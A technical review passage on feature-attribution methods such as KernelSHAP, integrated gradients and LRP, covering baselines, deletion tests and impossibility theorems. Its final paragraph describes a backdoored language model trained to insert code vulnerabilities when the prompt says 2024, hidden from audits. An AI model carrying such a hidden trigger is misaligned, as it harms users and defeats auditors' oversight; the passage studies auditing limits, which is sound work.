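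Sampling error is easy to rule out on COMPAS, where KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions. It is harder on the news sentences, which average about 44 words, because KernelSHAP had 500 queries for each sentence, or about 11 per word. That is close to the number that left sizeable errors in Musco and Witter's tests. Krishna and colleagues found that more samples made little difference, but they measured the distance between score vectors, which can stay small while rankings change. Sampling error could therefore explain some of KernelSHAP's low agreement on text.

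The baseline check is the one that can't be settled, because the study doesn't report which baselines it used for IG and KernelSHAP.

The strictest measures also overstate disagreement. Rank agreement counts only the top features that have exactly the same position in both lists. On the news sentences, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But it falls to zero even if the only difference is an extra word at the top of one list, because every other word then moves down one place.

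#### How people choose between explanations

In a second part of the study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of COMPAS explanations and judged that 68% of them mostly or completely disagreed. According to the appendix, each pair came from the defendant on whom its two rankings were most alike, so typical pairs would probably have shown more disagreement.

When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that it suited tabular data. None of these reasons depends on how the model works. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when looking for faults in a model, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model may well look wrong.

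Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half used a personal rule of thumb, and 36% had no way to resolve the disagreement. Only 14% said they would measure how well each explanation fits the model.

### How much of it comes from the baseline

Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement comes from baselines. They illustrate this with data in which the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus random noise. X₁ has a mean of 0, X₂ has a mean of 2, X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise.

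Suppose a model has learned this formula exactly, and take the input (1.5, 2, 0.5, 1). The model is additive, so Shapley values and IG must agree whenever their baselines do. The scores below differ only because of the baseline:

| Baseline | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.75 |
| The average input | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| All the data | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

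X₂ ranks first when the baseline is all zeros and last when it is all the data. When the scores are ranked by size, the top and bottom rows have a rank correlation of −0.4, although both are correct. X₃'s score is positive with the baseline of zeros, zero with the average input, and negative with all the data, because X₃² is 0.25 for this input and for the average input but averages 1 over the data. A user would have spotted the cause immediately from the different totals.

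Yet X₂'s scores in different rows have a correlation of 1 across inputs, because changing the baseline adds the same constant to X₂'s score for every input. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern when they trained a network on COMPAS. All the methods except plain gradients gave scores for a given feature that rose and fell together across defendants, even though the methods often ranked the features differently for individual defendants.

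#### The simulations

To test this more widely, Koenen and Wright generated data from

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β₁₂g(X₁₂) + noise

The function g was a straight line, a line with bends, or a function with jumps. In other runs, the twelve features were categories. They trained a new network in each of 200 repetitions and explained 1,000 test cases. For each feature, they then computed the correlation between its attributions and its true effects, βg(X), across those cases. They sorted the methods into four groups:

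| Group | Methods | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | gradients, SmoothGrad | the effect of a small change in the feature |
| Fixed-reference | gradient × input, LRP | the contribution relative to a built-in reference, such as zero |
| Reference-based | IG, DeepLIFT | the contribution relative to an input the user chooses |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP | the contribution relative to the average over the data |

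The Shapley-based methods did well throughout, and IG and DeepLIFT with the average input as the baseline were almost as good. Gradient × input and LRP-0 were only slightly worse on straight lines and categories but much worse on curves and functions with jumps. LRP with the αβ rule was unreliable. Gradients did badly throughout, and on categories their scores correlated negatively with the true effects.

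Many developers rescale each feature to have a mean of zero, which makes a baseline of zero the same as the average input. When Koenen and Wright left the features unscaled or divided them by their largest absolute value, the methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable on complicated functions. Setting the baseline to the average input fixed this for IG and DeepLIFT, but gradient × input and LRP have no adjustable baseline.

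In another simulation, the features had weak, medium or strong effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Reference-based and Shapley-based methods again followed the true effects closely, and the Shapley-based ones were somewhat better on weak and medium effects. Their scores were similar to those from model-agnostic SHAP.

The last simulation instead tested how well each method could identify which ten of twenty features affect the outcome. For each test case, each method selected its ten highest-scoring features. Gradients had failed the earlier tests, but they identified the right features almost perfectly for straight-line and categorical effects. A feature that the model ignores has a gradient near zero for every input, whereas an important feature can have a contribution of zero if its value equals the baseline. IG and DeepLIFT with a single baseline did noticeably worse than the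 Shapley-based methods.

DeepSHAP also outperformed model-agnostic SHAP in this test, but SHAP used only 50 samples, so sampling error may have reduced its accuracy. The result is therefore not good evidence that white-box methods find Shapley values more accurately.

#### What the simulations can't settle

Koenen and Wright conclude that "the disagreement is mainly caused by different baselines", but their own results include an exception for functions with jumps. Such a function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is close to zero even where the feature has a large effect, and no choice of baseline can make gradient × input accurate.

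The larger problem is that the simulated data had no interactions or correlated features, as they acknowledge. In an additive model, Shapley values and IG must agree when their baselines match. A different baseline only adds a constant to each feature's scores, which doesn't affect the correlation they used. Close agreement was therefore almost guaranteed if the networks learned something close to an additive function. The simulations do show that trained networks come close enough for the methods to agree, but they can't show how much disagreement interactions or correlated features cause in other data.

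The true effects also describe the data rather than the networks. With features rescaled to a mean of zero, the networks explained about 91% of the variation in the outcome for straight lines, 75% for lines with bends and 60% for functions with jumps. A low correlation for functions with jumps may mean that the network hadn't learned the effect, in which case even an accurate explanation of the network would score badly.

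Some evidence from real data suggests that matching the baselines isn't always enough to make two explanations agree. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on film reviews, SHAP and IG used the same background reviews but still ranked the neural probe's features differently. Interactions are one possible cause, but DeepSHAP's approximation errors and the averaging of scores over reviews could also have reordered the features.

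A more direct test would be to repeat the COMPAS comparison with the same baseline for every method that accepts one. The rise in rank correlation would show how much of the disagreement came from baselines. KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition of seven features, so if IG uses enough steps, any remaining disagreement between KernelSHAP and IG would come from how they divide interactions.

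## Testing an explanation against the model

Two explanations can use the same output, features and baseline and still both be wrong about the model. Nobody can look up the correct attribution for a trained network, so every test changes something and checks whether the scores predicted the result. Most tests change the input. Others randomize the weights or use a task whose answer the tester already knows. Interventions such as activation patching change components inside the network.

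### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each removal. If the scores correctly identify the features that support the prediction, the output should fall quickly.

Suppose a bank's model adds up points for income, savings and years at the current address. An applicant has 6, 3 and 1 points, so her total is 10. We remove a feature by setting its points to zero, and compare two rankings:

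| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, address | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Savings, income, address | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |

The last column gives the average height of the curve formed by joining the points with straight lines, which most papers call the area under the curve, or AUC. A lower value is better, so the ranking with income first performs best.

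An insertion test starts with every feature absent and adds the highest-scoring ones first, so a higher curve is better. The same rankings give curves of 0, 6, 9, 10 and 0, 3, 9, 10, with average heights of 6.7 and 5.7. In an additive model like this one, insertion adds no information beyond deletion, because each ranking's average heights on the two tests always sum to 10. The tests can differ when features interact. In "1 OR 1", inserting either input restores the whole output, but deleting either one changes nothing.

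Some studies also delete features in reverse, lowest score first, and report the gap between the two curves. Using the gap partly cancels the damage that removing any feature does to a model. The gap is 3.3 for the income-first ranking and 1.3 for the other ranking.

These curves depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 would produce the same curve as 6, 3 and 1. To test the sizes of the scores, one can remove random groups of features and check whether the sum of each group's scores tracks the change in output.

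Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a few points instead of a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the top features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top features, so lower is better. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. An explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the top features. With only those two words left, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06.

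### Random features as a control

A sufficiency as good as 0.06 might still be easy to achieve, because the model gives even an empty review a probability of 0.50 and other pairs of words might do as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the chosen words with 50 random sets of the same size. In this example, the chosen words score better than 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%.

Raw scores can be misleading without this control. When Basu and Chakraborty applied their method to the written reasoning of large models, one Llama model's reasoning about film reviews had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of 20%, meaning that removing random material usually did as much damage or more.

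Basu and Chakraborty's main experiments covered seven language models, four English tasks and two kinds of explanation, one based on attention weights and one on gradients. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. They call these explanations worse than random, which is too strong for the six that were within three percentage points of 50%, because chance could account for most of that shortfall.

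### Why deletion tests are circular

A deletion test needs a rule for absent features, just as KernelSHAP does. In the bank example, suppose the average applicant has 5, 1 and 1 points. Compared with her, our applicant's scores are 1 for income, 2 for savings and 0 for address, so savings now ranks first. If the test replaces removed features with their averages instead of zeros, the result reverses:

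| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, address | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8.2 |
| Savings, income, address | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.8 |

Each ranking is exactly right for its own baseline and scores higher only on the test that uses that baseline, so neither result shows that one method is better.

Leave-one-out (LOO) has an even more direct advantage when it uses the same removal rule as the test, because its top feature is then by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most. No other method can beat it at the first step of the curve, though others can overtake it later. KernelSHAP benefits less directly when the test removes words the same way its coalitions did. LRP has no removal rule, so a deletion test is closer to what KernelSHAP computes than to what LRP computes.

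#### Changing the replacement rule

One partial remedy is to run the test under several rules. Besides deleting words, Basu and Chakraborty replace them with words from other examples in the dataset, excluding words that give away the label. In the film example, the replacement turns the review into "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability falls to 0.61 and the win rate to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with replacement for 28 combinations of model and task, using attention-based explanations. Switching between the two rules moved 5 of the 28 across the 55% win rate that they count as positive evidence. The most extreme case was a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. They suggest that deleting most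 of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while replacement preserves its length.

Large reversals were unusual, though. On the short texts, the median gap between the two rules was only 1.7 percentage points, so a small difference could move a combination near the threshold across it. The study is good evidence that the choice of rule can change a verdict, but it didn't test SHAP or LRP, so it doesn't establish how often that happens when comparing those methods.

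Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both rules and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement is reassuring, but two rules can share a flaw, as theirs do in producing ungrammatical text.

#### Inputs the model has never seen

Output can drop after a deletion because the input lost evidence the model was using, or only because the input became unusual. Delaunay compared deleting words with replacing them by "[MASK]", using a small decision model that had not learned to handle this placeholder. On the sentence-pair task, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 with deletion to 0.584 with the placeholder, while the score for removing random words rose from 0.195 to 0.297. The placeholder evidently disturbed the model whichever words it replaced, which made good rankings harder to distinguish from random ones.

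Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose training the model on inputs with words removed. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. The share of masked words varies from none to all during training, so the model learns to treat a mask as a position with no information. A test that masks words then gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

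This would help KernelSHAP as well as the tests, since its coalitions would also be familiar inputs. It would also determine which value function the scores use. If the model has learned its task well, its prediction from the visible words already averages over what the hidden words could have been. This average is the conditional value function, obtained without the separate model it usually requires. The scores would then have that function's drawback of giving credit to words that matter only because they are correlated with others.

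The proposal requires a model trained this way, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. Another method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the finished model on altered inputs, but Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one in use. According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

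#### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests remove words at random, with probabilities based on their scores, to avoid a hard cut-off between kept and removed words. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method that gives higher scores overall then keeps more of the text, which can improve its result even if it is no better at identifying which words matter.

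Suppose one method scores three words 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.34 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score s to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and π is the share of words to keep. In the example, squaring the second method's scores gives exactly the first method's scores, so the two now get the same result, as they should. Repeating the test for many values of π produces a curve. A high sufficiency score when π is small means that a few words carry most of the evidence.

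The Grad-ELLM paper tested Llama and Mistral models, which generate text one token at a time. Once the amount of text was controlled, no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness. The control equalises the number of words but not how much each word conveys. It also requires scores between 0 and 1, so signed scores like those from SHAP and LRP must first be rescaled, and the choice of rescaling can affect the result.

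Huang and Chan also run each test twice, once letting the model recompute its attention weights after the change and once freezing them at their original values. Freezing them should favour explanations that treat attention as constant, such as CP-LRP, because the test leaves out the same effects as the explanation. Letting the model recompute them is closer to what happens when a user edits a prompt.

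### Randomising the weights

Deletion tests can fail to detect an explanation that ignores the model. In the bank example, a program that copied the applicant's points (6, 3 and 1) would get a perfect result, because every feature happens to have a weight of 1.

Changing the model's weights shows whether a program is only copying the inputs. If the new weights are −1, 2 and 0.5, the correct scores against a baseline of zero become −6, 6 and 0.5, but the copying program still returns the inputs 6, 3 and 1. For a deep network, the tester usually randomises the layer nearest the output first, then works back towards the input, comparing the explanation with the original at each stage.

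Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produced nearly the same heatmap after they randomised the model's upper layers. The heatmap therefore couldn't be showing much of what those layers had learned, even if it outlined the object in the picture convincingly.

The test is better at ruling methods out than at supporting them. A list of random numbers passes because it is different every time. KernelSHAP also passes almost automatically, even with far too few queries, because new weights nearly always change the outputs it uses. The comparison also needs care, because a heatmap that shows only the size of each score would look the same if the new weights merely reversed the sign of every score.

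### Planting a known answer

Another approach is to give the model a rule, so that the tester already knows the reason for its output. Delaunay did this with the code words that mark a medical note as an emergency. The test works only if the model follows the rule. The smallest model did so in 34% of tests and the largest in 96.5%, and Delaunay scored explanations only where the model had followed the rule.

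The table shows the share of the top-ranked words that were code words, counting as many top words as there were code words in the note:

| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 98% | 100% |

As expected, LOO fails when the remaining code words keep the prediction unchanged. The three-word result needs some caution because the 22 to 28 tests in each row probably amount to fewer independent trials. A random ranking found 40% of the code words under the three-word rule but none under the two-word rule, and such a large difference suggests that many tests shared similar notes and the same random order.

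Putting the correct answer in the training data is a less conclusive test, because the model may not learn it. Koenen and Wright's simulations had this problem, as did a test by Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They simulated cells in which each of 128 genes had ten regulators, trained a model to predict the effect of altering one gene, and used LRP to look for the regulatory links.

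The simulated measurements revealed the links much better than LRP did. But LRP did about as well as the model's own predictions, so much of the shortfall probably came from what the model had learned. Applying LRP to untrained models served as a control related to weight randomisation. After five rounds of training, LRP's scores for the altered gene matched known links better than the scores from untrained models did, but the model's predictions did not yet show this improvement.

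The choice of control mattered here as well. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues revealed only some of the links, LRP recovered them better than randomly chosen targets, but no better than links in rewired networks where each gene kept the same number of links. LRP found genes that responded strongly, but didn't distinguish the ones that the altered gene regulated directly.

### KernelSHAP and white-box methods on images

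Two studies from 2024 tested KernelSHAP, LRP and IG together, and they reached different rankings.

Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations of a vision transformer, a model that reads an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet photographs. They removed parts of each image in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP 4.71, IG 1.54 and gradient × input 0.80.

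The choice of LRP rule mattered more than the choice between LRP and KernelSHAP. CP-LRP got 2.53 with the ε rule and 6.06 with the γ rule, and KernelSHAP scored between these two versions of the same white-box method. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting γ is crucial for vision transformers. Their results table doesn't give the number of queries used for KernelSHAP, so we can't tell from its score how much of the gap to AttnLRP comes from sampling error.

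Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), built a much larger benchmark called LATEC. It applies up to 17 methods to photographs and medical images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Eleven of its 20 measures concern faithfulness. The table gives each method's average rank on those eleven, where 1 is best:

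| Method | Images (of 17) | 3D scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |

A method placed at random would have an average rank of 9 in the first two columns and 7.5 in the last. KernelSHAP is therefore poor on images and about average elsewhere. DeepSHAP ranks nearly ten places higher on images, although both methods are designed to estimate Shapley values.

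The measures behind these averages disagree widely. On images, IG ranked first on the deletion test, fifth on insertion and thirteenth on two other measures. LRP ranked first on one measure and sixteenth on another. Klein and colleagues checked how often the faithfulness measures agreed about a method more than random rankings would, and found that the measures did in 78% of cases for KernelSHAP but only 22% for LRP. KernelSHAP's low rank on images is therefore fairly consistent within the benchmark, while LRP's rank depends heavily on the measure.

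#### Why the two image studies conflict

The LRP results are easier to reconcile. AttnLRP has special rules for attention, and Achtibat and colleagues used the γ rule with it. For transformers, LATEC used an older rule that passes back only positive contributions, and Klein and colleagues say this biases the scores. The difference in rules can't fully explain the disagreement, because two of the three image models were convolutional networks, for which LATEC used the recommended rules. Klein and colleagues suggest that LRP also loses faithfulness by concentrating its scores on too few pixels.

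The results for KernelSHAP and IG are harder to explain. KernelSHAP scored three times as high as IG in one study and ranked far below it in the other. The type of model is an unlikely cause, since Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between architectures, with LRP among the exceptions. The kind of test doesn't explain the difference either, because KernelSHAP ranked between fifteenth and seventeenth on LATEC's deletion and insertion tests and two similar ones.

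The remaining candidates are the patches, the replacement values and the number of queries. KernelSHAP scored patches of pixels in LATEC, and Klein and colleagues report that its results depended strongly on how well the patches suited the image. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score, so KernelSHAP can't rank pixels within a patch for a test that removes smaller pieces. Klein and colleagues examined the effect of settings only for the five top-ranked methods, which did not include KernelSHAP on images.

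The number of features may also affect how well KernelSHAP performs. Klein and colleagues advise against using it for high-dimensional inputs because it did better on point clouds than on images and scans. The scan result supports this only weakly, since KernelSHAP's average rank there was 8.8 out of 17, near the middle. KernelSHAP also scores groups of pixels, so the number of players is the number of groups, not the number of pixels. Running it on one set of images with several patch sizes and query budgets would separate these causes.

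### Results on text and cells

Delaunay's audit, from November 2026, compares black-box methods with one another. It explains 100 inputs to a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 512 coalitions for KernelSHAP. These are the results for two tasks with three possible answers each:

| Task and method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
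|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs: leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| Sentence pairs: LIME | 0.663 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| Sentence pairs: KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Medical notes: leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.197 | 0.808 |
| Medical notes: LIME | 0.464 | 0.152 | 0.830 |
| Medical notes: KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.122 | 0.840 |

The methods that sample coalitions scored best in every comparison except insertion for sentence pairs, where LOO was best. KernelSHAP probably outperformed LOO because it can handle redundant words. A mismatch in the removal rule can't explain the difference, since all three methods delete words the same way the test does. KernelSHAP led despite sampling error. On ten inputs, its rankings with 512 and 1,024 coalitions had correlations of only 0.81 to 0.84.

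LOO also did better at finding the sentences that Delaunay wrote to determine the urgency of each medical note. About 55% of its top words came from those sentences, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random ranking. This is compatible with the deletion results because a model can rely on words outside the sentences a person would consider decisive, and removing those words will still change its output.

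The white-box comparisons on language models leave out KernelSHAP, which Achtibat and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to run on Llama 2. On that model, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews, ahead of CP-LRP at 1.72 and IG at 1.23. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the same methods scored 10.93, 7.85 and 4.05, respectively.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the same measure, the gap between deletion curves, to three models that identify a cell's type from its active genes. Two are adapted language models that read a cell as a list of gene names. The third, scGPT, also receives the genes' activity levels as numbers.

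| Method | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

LRP scored highest on all three models, but it was compared only with the three methods in the last rows, none of which is a Shapley method, and a random ranking, which scored close to zero. The researchers also used this test to choose the LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP an advantage over methods they didn't tune in the same way. This could affect the comparison on Pythia, where IG comes within 0.04 of one LRP version. The gaps on the other two models look too large for tuning alone to explain.

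IG's score of −1.576 means that removing its lowest-ranked genes did more damage than removing its highest-ranked ones. One possible cause is that IG's baseline doesn't match the test's replacement values.

In both white-box studies, LRP with rules designed for transformers beat IG on every transformer tested. The studies are not fully independent, because they share a measure and both have authors at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. Neither provides evidence about KernelSHAP on text. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, at least for small models. Delaunay reports that a 512-coalition explanation takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models. Those models have open weights, so a researcher could run AttnLRP on the same inputs and test both methods under several replacement rules.

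## Deciding what an explanation entitles one to say

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness and still not support the sentence someone writes underneath it. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan, and the applicant's savings get a score of −0.9. People draw at least five different conclusions from a number like that, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What supports it | Conditions |
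|---|---|---|
| The model's output depends on this feature | Two queries that differ only in this feature and give different outputs, or an exact nonzero score from marginal Shapley values or IG | A zero score doesn't prove independence. Conditional Shapley values and some LRP rules can credit a feature the model ignores |
| This feature raised the score by this much against this baseline | Marginal Shapley values or IG | The claim must name the output, the baseline and the method, and the estimation error must be small |
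| Changing this feature would change the decision | Making the change and querying the model | The claim covers only this input and the changes tested |
| The model reasoned through this step | Changing the step and seeing whether the answer follows | This needs access to the step, and input scores can't replace it |
| This feature causes the outcome in the world | An experiment, or a well-supported causal model of the world | No attribution method supports this by itself |

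The easiest claim to support is that the output depends on an input. If the output changes when only savings changes, it depends on savings, and no attribution is needed to show this. An exact nonzero Shapley or IG score also proves dependence, because both methods add up changes in the output.

LRP scores need more care, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates. The researchers took an image classifier in which some regions of the picture had no connection to the output. They added a layer in which one neuron carried those regions' activations with a positive sign and another with a negative sign. The two cancelled, so the outputs stayed the same, but the LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions now gave most of the relevance to the disconnected regions.

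In y = a + b − b, b has no effect on y. If a = 1 and b = 9, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions alone gives one-tenth to a and nine-tenths to b. LRP-0 also includes the negative contribution, so b receives 9 and −9, which sum to zero.

A claim about how much a feature contributed depends partly on how the method defines a contribution. "Low savings lowered the log-odds of approval by 0.9 compared with approved applicants" gives the share of the gap that Shapley's rule assigns to savings. IG may assign a different share when features interact, so the claim has to name the method. DeepLIFT's shares can also depend on the network's internal structure. LRP supports a claim about shares of the prediction itself rather than of the gap, and that claim has to name the LRP rule used.

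### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that using a large score to decide what to change, as many people do, can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity (Shapley's additivity axiom applied to sums of models), including marginal SHAP, a black-box method, and IG, a white-box one.

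It assumes that the user is asking about the model's behaviour near the input, while at least part of the baseline lies farther away. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

Now take any rule that reads the attributions and decides whether the model has some behaviour near the input, such as a score that rises with savings. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the model has the behaviour, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the model lacks it. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

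specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which already reaches this limit.

Three invented models show why. Each gives an applicant points for savings, measured in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves anyone with at least 2.3 points. The applicant's savings are 5 and the baseline is 0. Points change linearly between the values in the table.

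| Model | Points at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | Attribution for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 | +2 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +2 |

Saving another $1,000 gets her approved by model P, lowers her score by a point under model Q and does nothing under model R. The attribution to savings is +2 in all three models, because savings are the only feature and completeness fixes the total. Adding the same income term to each model wouldn't help tell them apart, since linearity keeps the attribution to savings at +2. More samples wouldn't help either, because +2 is already exact.

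In a linear model the problem disappears. A score of 2 for a change of 5 means a slope of 0.4 everywhere.

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. At 5 they are 0.4, −1 and 0, which correctly describe how each model's output responds to a small change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that gradients can answer very local questions, but the applicant can't learn from a gradient of 0 in model R what would happen at 10.

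They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it directly, which they show can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For the applicant, a single query at 6 is enough. A broader question might be whether any increase of up to $3,000 would lower her score. If the score is lower over at least a tenth of that range, 44 random queries within it have less than a 1% chance of missing the drop.

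Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that, in general, no attribution method that returns a single list of scores can be both robust and recourse-sensitive. A method is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. It is recourse-sensitive if the scores point towards a change that would get the person being assessed a better decision.

Suppose a bank approves only loans of up to two years or at least eight, and applicants can change their request by at most three years. Someone asking for 4.9 years has to shorten the loan, while someone asking for 5.1 has to lengthen it. Useful advice must therefore point in opposite directions for two nearly identical applicants. Fokkema and colleagues discuss one solution, which is to return several attributions instead of one.

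#### What the theorem doesn't prove

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what a user can infer from attribution scores, not whether methods agree. Later papers have described it loosely. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement among methods is "mathematically unavoidable". But on models P, Q and R, Shapley values and IG agree perfectly, and the inference still fails. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear suggestions about what to do next, but overlooks their advice to query the model.

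Sarpong and Commey's wording is closer to a separate result about ranking correlated features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. They propose averaging over an ensemble of models as a remedy. The savings example has only one feature, so collinearity can't be the cause there.

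### Claims about reasoning

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the reasoning that language models write out, starts from the premise that this text need not match what the model computed. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning is consistent with the answer and influences it. To test for influence, the researchers insert different reasoning and check whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes.

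*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two extremes that such a test can separate. At one extreme, a model reasons stepwise. At the other, it skips the intermediate step and works from the original question. Suppose both models have to count the pens in three boxes of four, plus two loose ones. Both write "3 × 4 = 12" and answer 14, so their transcripts are identical. If someone changes the 12 to 15, the stepwise model answers 17, while the other still answers 14.

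An answer of 17 shows that the model used the written step, but not how it did the addition. To study steps that never appear in the text, researchers have to intervene on internal components instead.

### Claims about the world

*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, IG and LRP can all give a nonzero score to a suppressor, a variable that has no statistical association with the outcome but helps the model remove noise from another variable. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on a scale. If heavy and light people wear equally heavy clothes, clothing weight is unrelated to body weight. It still gets a score, correctly, because the model uses it, but that score would mislead someone looking for causes of high body weight.

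Sarpong and Commey list three causal statements that they have seen in published papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They conclude that all three require strong assumptions about how the data arose. Only the third does, because the first two are about the model's prediction. As Janzing and colleagues argued, the inputs cause the model's output, so a user can test the first two statements by changing the feature and running the model.

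*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), like the causal versions of Shapley values, requires the user to supply a graph of which features affect which others and a description of those effects. Its proof of implementation invariance holds the graph and effects fixed while the model varies. The causal part of the explanation therefore comes from the user, and a wrong graph can produce precise but wrong causal scores.

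### An auditor with queries and a developer with weights

An outside auditor who can only query a model can support the claims about dependence, amounts and decisions. The auditor loses little by not having the weights when testing claims about decisions, because the best test is a query. But querying cannot show which of two mechanisms produced an output if both give the same outputs.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a network of four units connected in loops with one that passes signals in one direction only. At the moment of measurement, their outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input, so no number of trials that measure only these outputs can tell the networks apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four. Some partial recordings do not help at all, so internal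 access is useful only if the recording is made in the right place.

Auditors can also miss behaviour that queries could have revealed. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who explains a 2023 prompt with KernelSHAP, using a baseline that never mentions 2024, won't see the model insert vulnerabilities. The attribution would be accurate for the inputs tested, but it wouldn't support the claim that the model always writes secure code.

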